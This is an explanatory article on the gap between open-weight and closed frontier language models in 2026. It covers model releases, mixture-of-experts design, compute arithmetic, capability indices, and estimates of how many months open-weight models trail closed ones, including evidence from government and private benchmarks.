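# Open-weight versus closed frontier models: how training scale, serving efficiency and hardware access shape the gap

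## What are open-weight and closed models?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots run on these models, and so do "agents", systems that write software or carry out office tasks over many steps. A model's abilities depend mostly on its weights (or parameters), the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. The weights are expensive to produce, but the program that does arithmetic with them is short by comparison, and good versions of it are free.

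A closed model stays on computers that its maker or a partner company controls, and customers send it text over the internet and get text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI makes the same distinction in *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its studies. A model can be open-weight whatever its licence, and whether or not its maker also publishes its data and code.

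The strongest models available to the public in December 2026 are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model trailed them by about three months as of 3 December. People disagree about why the gap is that small and whether it will stay that way.

### What a download contains

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about four and a half bits per weight, which means the weights are rounded very coarsely. Developers round weights to save memory, and some let users choose how much. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and comes in three versions, according to the software directory TrustList's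 *Ergo*: 2.22 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight, 1.17 terabytes at eight, and 626 gigabytes at four.

The weight files need separate software to run. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives a few lines of instructions for loading the weights into vLLM, a free program for serving models. A machine with enough memory can then answer requests much as a commercial service would. The largest models need a rack of specialised chips to provide that memory.

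Although renting a model is easier, Amazon (2026) cites customers who want to run one on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Adapting usually means training the downloaded model a little further. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists several cases, including Nous Research's adaptation of Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from Alibaba, and a version of Kimi K3 that the company Fireworks retrained to reason at less length before answering. Many users rent an open-weight model without downloading it, either from its developer or from a host, a company that serves models it did not train. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that Ergo, for instance, is available both as a download and through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

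A download is also permanent. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, announced that from 14 September it would answer every request for its V4-Pro model with the newer V4.1-Flash. Customers of DeepSeek's own service could not keep the old model, but anyone who had the V4-Pro weights could keep running it, an option that a closed lab's customers never have. Permanence also means that a developer cannot recall a copy or cut off somebody who misuses it.

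### Open weights are not open source

Open-source software comes with its source code, which a programmer can use to rebuild the program. Weights are closer to the finished program. To rebuild a model, an outsider would need the training code, the settings and the training data, or at least a full account of where the data came from and how the developer filtered it. Developers rarely publish all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the "data recipe" asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Many open-weight models also carry their maker's own licence, with conditions that an ordinary open-source licence would not allow.

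Some releases include more than weights. A Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code for a national model, as Mozilla notes. The chip company Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights, training data, recipes and practice environments, although DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* ranks the model's performance below the top tier.

The missing training recipe matters for the gap between open and closed models because a rival that downloads Kimi K3 gets its design and trained weights but not the training data. The rival also cannot easily tell which of Moonshot's choices made the model good.

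### From raw text to a working model

Models handle text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. The vocabulary of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, has about 160,000 of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes long stretches of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After trillions of such steps the model has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, but it still only continues documents, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

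Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Part of it is more text prediction, on worked examples of good answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Coding suits this method because a computer can run the code and test whether it works.

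Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much can depend on post-training. Moonshot built it from Kimi K3 instead of pretraining a new model, applying far more computing power to post-training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The score on a test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, though the size of the gain deserves some caution because the test is Moonshot's own and is private. Moonshot released the weights only 100 days after those of K3.

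### Total and active parameters

In a "dense" model every parameter takes part in producing every token. Qwen3.8-27B is dense, so each token costs it a pass through all 27 billion numbers. Nearly all the largest open-weight models use a different design, the mixture of experts. Here most layers of the network contain many parallel sub-networks, the experts. A small component, the router, scores the experts for the token at hand and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs and passes the sum on to the next layer, where another router makes a fresh choice. (The name misleads a little. Nobody assigns one expert to law and another to chemistry; whatever division of labour there is emerges in training.)

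In Kimi K3.1 Pro, each token goes through 16 of the 896 routed experts in a layer, plus two that are always on, according to Raschka. Only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, are active for a given token. In DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, the number of active parameters varies. DeepSeek puts it at 8 billion while the model processes a user's input and 16 billion while it writes the reply.

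So a model now has two sizes. The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts and all of them have to be in memory.

### Training once, serving every time

A developer pays for training once. Serving (or inference) is running the finished model to answer requests, and it costs money for every token. The computation for both is often measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

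The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, and this takes about twice as much work, another 4. That gives the standard rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

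Take DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and which is now an old model. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total of 671 billion parameters by mistake would make the answer 18 times too high. Even when applied correctly, the rule is an approximation. It leaves out the experiments before the final run, reinforcement learning, and part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Leaving out reinforcement learning hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, since all of post-training took well under 1% of the chip time that DeepSeek reported, but it could matter a lot for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

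Serving needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, or 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3. By this estimate, serving has used as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which is about 44 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. Real costs differ from this estimate because chips often wait for data from memory during serving.

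A developer can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, because a smaller model trained on more text may match a larger one. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that the best model for a fixed training budget trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 per active parameter, which was typical. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that recent open-weight models had trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio.

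A closed lab pays for both training and serving its model, and recovers those costs from its customers. The developer of an open-weight model pays for training, but anyone with the hardware can serve the model and earn income from doing so.

### Who makes them

The leading closed models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (the Gemini 4 family). None of them publishes parameter counts, so outsiders can only estimate how much computing power went into these models. Raschka ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 3 December 2026. He adds that labs may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. Here, "frontier" means the best score of any *publicly available* model.

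Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Moonshot AI is ahead with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November. DeepSeek's current model is V4.1-Flash, which it updated on 17 October (TechNode, *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*, 2026), and a larger V4.1-Pro is still to come. Alibaba publishes the Qwen family in many sizes. Z.ai's best open-weight model is GLM-5.3. Its newer model, GLM-5.4, was available only through Z.ai's own service when it launched on 23 November. Z.ai promised to release the weights after "necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026), and GLM-5.4 is a closed model until it does.

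In the United States, Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, and Raschka ranks it first among American open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab also publish weights, as does Mistral in France.

Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China, according to Mozilla's reading of the site's rankings. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many different services. Its customers compare models before choosing, so open-weight models probably have a much smaller share of AI use as a whole.

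### The dispute

Some people argue that closed labs lead because of scale and will keep leading. More computing power allows longer pretraining, more reinforcement learning and more experiments. Closed labs can fund it from customer revenue, while American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese rivals can buy. Moonshot's own account gives this view some support. The company attributes the gains of K3.1 Pro to reinforcement learning in which each increment of computing power brings "stable, predictable returns". If that is right, a richer lab can make further gains by spending more on computing power.

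The other camp holds that efficiency and copying keep the lead short. It still most often cites DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said it had trained for $5.576 million, a figure that covers the final run but not the earlier research. Good designs also spread fast. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, Moonshot built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published architecture within months, and Z.ai used DeepSeek's method for handling long texts in GLM-5. Developers can also learn from closed models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

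Neither argument is complete. Closed labs can read DeepSeek's papers too, so published designs lower everybody's costs and do not close the gap by themselves. The argument from efficiency and copying therefore holds only if following is cheaper than leading. The argument from scale has to account for why the lag is only a matter of months if scale matters so much. If scale determines the lag, it should lengthen as training bills outgrow what a company that gives its weights away can afford, whereas if efficiency and copying determine it, it should stay at a few months however much the leaders spend.

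## How many months behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time between its release and the earlier release of the first closed model to score at least as high. The result depends on which test is used, which date is used when a model has more than one release date, and how to treat scores that differ by less than the measurement error. Estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to about six months, and these choices account for most of the spread.

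### From scores to months

Raschka's version is the simplest. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scores 337 on the index he uses. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

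The lag of the best open-weight model therefore grows by a day every day and drops when a better one is released. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model overtook K3 in between, the lag reached 195 days before falling to 64. Recording the lag only on release days gives 95 and 64 days, or two to three months, while averaging it over every day between the two releases gives 145 days, or nearly five months. The release-day figure is the better guide to how fast open developers follow, but the daily average is closer to the lag that users of open-weight models experience.

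The release date can be ambiguous too. Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 16 July but promised the weights for 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 was in effect closed for those eleven days. Using the earlier date would cut its lag from 95 days to 84.

All of these figures look backward: they give the time since closed models were where the best open-weight model is now. The forward-looking lag is the time that open-weight models will need to reach today's closed frontier, and it can only be a forecast. Suppose the closed frontier is *g* points ahead, closed models gain *c* points a year and open-weight models gain *o* points a year. With steady progress on both sides,

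backward-looking lag = *g* / *c*

forward-looking lag = *g* / *o*

The two are equal if both groups improve at the same pace. If closed models improve faster, the forward-looking lag is the longer one.

Progress comes in jumps, and a backward-looking lag doesn't account for the latest one. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The release made the leader much harder to catch, but it didn't change K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag on 3 December, which is counted from the date Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337.

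### How an index combines many tests

A single benchmark covers a narrow skill and stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so most lag estimates use an index that combines several. The simplest kind is a weighted average, such as the Intelligence Index, which scores models from 0 to 100 using benchmarks and weights chosen by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an essay on Kimi K3, criticizes this method on two grounds. Agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight, and the index ignores benchmark difficulty, so a gain on an easy test can count for as much as a gain on a very hard one. The essay still accepts that the rankings match users' experience well, and it regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Scores are also hard to compare over time because Artificial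 Analysis replaces benchmarks from one version of the index to the next. Raschka avoids this problem by using the company's separate Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

Epoch AI does without hand-set weights. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks by a method from the design of exams, item response theory. The method assumes that each model has one underlying capability and that each benchmark has two properties. The difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope describes how sharply scores rise around that point. Together they give the score to expect:

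expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 98%. The first ten points of capability raise the score by 38 percentage points and the next ten by only 10, so the test separates models near its difficulty well and much stronger ones badly. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates this effect with a toy model fitted to Epoch's data. A score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, would put a model's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4.

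A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. This works because some models have been tested on both an older and a newer benchmark, and their results show how much harder the newer one is. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls this "stitching" benchmarks together. A model doesn't need results on every benchmark to get an ECI score, but Epoch AI requires at least four.

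Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. It found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

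Epoch changed the statistics behind the index in November 2026. The old method found the best-fitting scores and then estimated their uncertainty by resampling the benchmark results. The new Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown, then narrows those ranges using the benchmark results to give a probability for each possible score. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra now has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. They add that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average, which is too little to invalidate the older lag estimates.

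*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out a weakness in how the new method handles perfect scores. The formula's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would fit best with unlimited capability. Whoever fits the curve therefore has to replace perfect scores with a number slightly below 100%, and the choice of number affects the results. This choice presumably matters most for the strongest models, which have the most near-perfect scores.

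### One model on three indices

Kimi K3 shows how much the estimated gap depends on the index. When it appeared in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second, behind Claude Fable 5, on a private test of long office tasks and first on a test of automated business workflows. On the company's Intelligence Index, K3 came third among all models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put K3 about a month and a half behind, because its score on that index fell between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days before K3's launch.

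The same essay calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, from February and March, so the lag became 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The essay counts from K3's launch on 16 July. Raschka counts from the release of the weights and always picks the first closed model at or above the score. Applying his rule to all three indices makes them easier to compare. (His own figure of 95 days leads back to 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.)

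| Index | First closed model at Kimi K3's level | Its release date | K3's lag on 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 48 days |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 144 days |

The longest lag is three times the shortest, and two indices from the same company differ by a factor of two.

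K3's uneven abilities explain much of this. It was at or near the frontier in coding and agent work, which carry most of the weight in the Intelligence Index, but on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Other skills have their own lags. In cybersecurity, for instance, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is half a year or more behind.

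The shorter lag may be the relevant one for a company choosing a coding agent. The ECI seems better for answering the general question, since it is broader and nobody sets its weights by hand. But K3's score rested on only a handful of benchmarks, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In the scores Epoch AI published in May, the first closed model above the bottom of that range is GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the first above the top is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. K3's lag at launch could therefore be anywhere from just under three months to about seven. Even the low end is almost double the month and a half that the Intelligence Index gives. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* gave a similar estimate, based on judgement, that the model had cut a gap of six to nine months to "say 3-5 months".

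The projected lag was longer still. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched for a limited group in April 2026 and which the essay puts at an ECI of 161. A straight line through the best Chinese scores reaches that level in March 2027, eleven months after the launch. Separate lines for the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, give lags of 8.6 and 8.8 months, with uncertainty ranges that together run from about 7 to 12 months. The central forecast for Moonshot is 23 December 2026. Mythos Preview was never open to the public, and counting instead from the release of Claude Fable 5, which came out two months later and scored 160, would shorten each lag by two months.

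By a rough calculation, the forward-looking lag for December 2026 is seven months if Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI, as it does on Raschka's index. That assumption is generous, since K3 did worse on the ECI than on Raschka's index. Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Fable 5.2 has 174. Moonshot would therefore have eight points to make up, which would take seven months at the 13.8 points a year that the essay estimated the company gains. So the best open-weight model could be three months behind, looking backward, and still need seven months to reach the current leader.

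### Averages over many models

Comparisons between individual models are noisy, and Epoch AI has twice calculated an average gap. Its first study, in October 2025, covered models released since January 2023. For each score that both groups had reached, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The average came to 3.5 months, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI rounded the average to three months in its headline. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

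In the second study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The four-month estimate depends on how Epoch defined "significantly". To allow for noise, Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of those refits, which is a lenient rule. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

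Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a single-model example of the same effect. Raschka estimates that it was 71 days behind. In its October study, Epoch rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the day, which makes the lag zero. The two models' ECI scores at the time were 128 and 130, a difference too small for the test to detect.

The lenient rule is useful for checking whether open-weight models might already have caught up with a given closed model. The strict figure looks like a better estimate of the most likely lag. The gap in points supports it, because the frontier advances 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap equals about seven months.

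Epoch described the gap in its second study as slightly larger than in the first, but this is weak evidence that the gap grew. The first study's confidence interval easily includes four months, the two studies averaged differently, and the first covered nearly three years while the second covered five months. Epoch also noted in October that several recent open-weight models did not yet have enough test results to be included.

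Mozilla instead estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. METR records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 manages tasks of about 12 hours by this measure. Mozilla fitted trends to the data and found that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. Task length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

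Closed models double every 5.5 months, so they take 4.4 months to improve by a factor of 1.74, which is the current gap. Open-weight models are therefore where closed models were 4.4 months ago, and this is the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag is only 3.1 months, because open-weight models double faster and need less time to reach the level closed models are at now. The different doubling times imply that both lags will change. If both trends continued, the backward-looking lag would shrink by nearly five months a year, and open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

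That is a lot to infer from a fit that Mozilla itself labels a simplified reproduction. Long tasks are expensive to construct and time, so there are few at the top of the range, where the leading models now are. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Is the lag shrinking?

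In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted how many months open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on about 3 December 2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) used this date as the headline, somewhat jokingly, and then checked it against 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across all 18 had stayed almost constant at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other measures it had grown moderately.

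Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for 3 December 2026, which can be compared with the prediction. He used a different index from Dborin, so the test is imperfect, but the choice of index can't easily explain such a large miss. The saw-edge pattern doesn't explain it either, since K3.1 Pro was already 64 days behind on the day its weights came out.

The lag on the Intelligence Index had shown little sign of falling steadily in the months before. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), whose data end in June, gives a lag of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the smallest on record at that point, and 3.4 months for the later GLM-5.2. The lag fell again in July with Kimi K3. Extrapolations from the index also depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. A month after Dborin, the essay on Kimi K3 used S-shaped curves, because scores cannot exceed 100, and the projected crossing point moved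 to late 2027.

The start of the decline is doubtful as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the peak lag at 9.8 months, with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, which the index ranks level with Claude 3 Opus. But the series applies the 2026 version of the index to models of every age. Its benchmarks are hard enough to separate current models, so older models score close together near the bottom, and the article warns that the order of the 2023 models is noisy. The ECI also includes many older benchmarks. By the scores in Epoch AI's October 2025 study, the first closed model above DeepSeek-V3 was o1-preview, released only three and a half months earlier, so the ECI shows no ten-month peak at DeepSeek-V3.

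In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) from the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models, because developers design each test for the models of its time and then train new models until it is too easy. They divided the history into eras of early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agents (since 2025). For each era, they chose a few benchmarks from the period, expressed every score as a percentage of the era's best, and took a simple average. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

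Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI offered that model to developers. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 closed the initial gap to OpenAI's o1 in 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era, and they call the trend "remarkably consistent".

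Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the same results contain others. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agent benchmarks, and it took six months for GLM-5.2 to pass GPT-5.2. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third, from 8.5 to 6 months. In the first era, DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.5 points of GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release. In date order, the catch-up times are about 17, 7, 8.5, 4.8 and 6 months. They get shorter, but most of the drop had happened by the end of 2024.

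Cloutier and colleagues also question how well the scores reflect real work. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they prefer Fable for daily use. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to developers training on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

Even if the lag had really halved, that would not mean open-weight models were catching up with the frontier, because the lag is measured from the *first* closed model of each era. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already replaced that model with Opus 4.6 and then Opus 4.7. Open developers can get quicker at copying each new kind of model without getting any closer to the newest closed one.

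Evidence for a growing lag comes mainly from the ECI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the trend lines for American and Chinese models never cross. Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year, while no Chinese lab gains more than about 16. Anthropic's rate depends heavily on one model, however, and falls to 18 if Mythos Preview is left out.

Much the same set of models can show a lag that is halving, constant or growing, depending on the measure. The lag shrinks on an index that includes a lot of coding, because open-weight models have caught up most in that area. Mozilla's doubling times, which come mostly from software tasks, also suggest a shrinking lag. The lag stays constant if every benchmark counts equally, and grows on the ECI's trend lines and on most of Dborin's measures outside coding. The constant average seems the safest of these findings for the period up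 to mid-2026, since it depends least on any one skill. However, it comes from a single company's tests and gives a narrow benchmark as much weight as a broad one.

All the trends are based on few observations. Of the 324 open-weight models in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, only 23 beat every earlier open-weight model, and the others don't affect the lag. Epoch's average for early 2026 covers 148 days, but by its own scores only about four models held the open-weight lead in that time. A single strong release can therefore substantially widen or narrow the gap. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was five ECI points behind the best closed one on 1 September 2026, and the gap "resets every release cycle". Ten weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the closed record by five points.

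## Do public benchmarks understate the gap?

Public benchmarks probably do understate the gap, though by less than the most striking comparisons suggest. Their questions circulate online and end up in training data unless the developer filters them out. A developer can also generate practice tasks in the style of a well-known test, or keep whichever training settings raise the score on it. All of this raises the score more than it improves the model at other work. Closed labs can do the same, so it hides part of the gap only if open-weight developers do more of it or gain more from it.

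### Government tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed itself to a list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the model did badly. These are some of the scores, in percent:

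| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | yes | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | yes | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | yes | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | yes | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
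| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | partly | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro is close to the leaders on science and mathematics, but its programming results depend on the test. It trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark well known to developers, and by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private.

That looks like tuning, but the same scores give two reasons for doubt. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, has a profile much like V4 Pro's, so if SWE-Bench Verified flatters V4 Pro, it flatters GPT-5.4 mini just as much. And V4 Pro does badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond too, although those puzzles are public. (CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of them.)

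A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that some tests have become too easy to separate strong models. For example, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

This evidence doesn't rule out that DeepSeek tuned its models for the benchmarks it advertises. It has little reason to tune for hacking puzzles that it doesn't advertise, so one would expect a low score on them whether or not it tuned for the others. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish. The difference between a two-month gap and an eight-month gap therefore reflects selective reporting, easy tests and perhaps tuning, but CAISI's data can't show how much each contributes.

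CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro, about six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding when Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are both closer to the frontier than CAISI found, but V4 Pro is the closer of the two.

CAISI isn't a neutral party. A White House plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its parent agency, NIST, counts it among its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, such as its finding that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks for which it compared costs.

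### Private tests against public ones

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, covers more tests and a longer period. It uses nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions aren't openly available. In the study, open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

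Ihle and colleagues marked thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. When the same two models were the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted the pair only once. They dated each lag by the open-weight model's release and excluded thresholds that no open-weight model had yet crossed. This left about 110 measurements, and they drew smoothed trend lines through them.

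These lags are longer than lags measured only from a model's best score, such as Raschka's. When a new open-weight model crosses several thresholds at once, the lower ones count too, and closed models may have crossed those long before. For example, a reader of the study worked out that the highest thresholds V4 Pro crossed on ARC-AGI-2 would give a lag of five months and the lower ones eight or nine, and one of the study's authors agreed with this reading. The ratio between the private and public lags is therefore more informative than either lag alone.

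Incomplete testing may distort the ratio, however. If a benchmark's owner skips several open-weight models, the measured lag keeps growing until it tests the next one. Readers pointed out that METR and the ARC Prize Foundation, which together run three of the eight private benchmarks, had tested few recent Chinese models. Ihle and colleagues tried to correct for this by dropping thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to make these judgements and overruled it in several cases, each time to keep a measurement.

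Faulty hosting can also make the private lag look longer. Owners of private tests don't want to send their questions to a model's developer, so they often use open-weight models through another host that promises to keep no data. Each host runs the weights with its own software, and a bug or a badly chosen setting can make the model slightly worse. Testers can catch large faults by comparing hosts, but small ones are hard to spot. Ihle and colleagues use such hosts for their own test, WeirdML, and report that METR and Epoch AI do the same.

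CAISI avoided the problem by running GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce scores Z.ai had published. Small choices still affected the scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Closed labs have had some access to the "private" questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see most of its problems. To test a closed lab's models, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its puzzles to the lab's own service, whereas it tests open-weight models on other companies' servers. If any of this access helped closed models, they reached the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag is too long. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each appear in two versions, so this concern applies to half of the private benchmarks.

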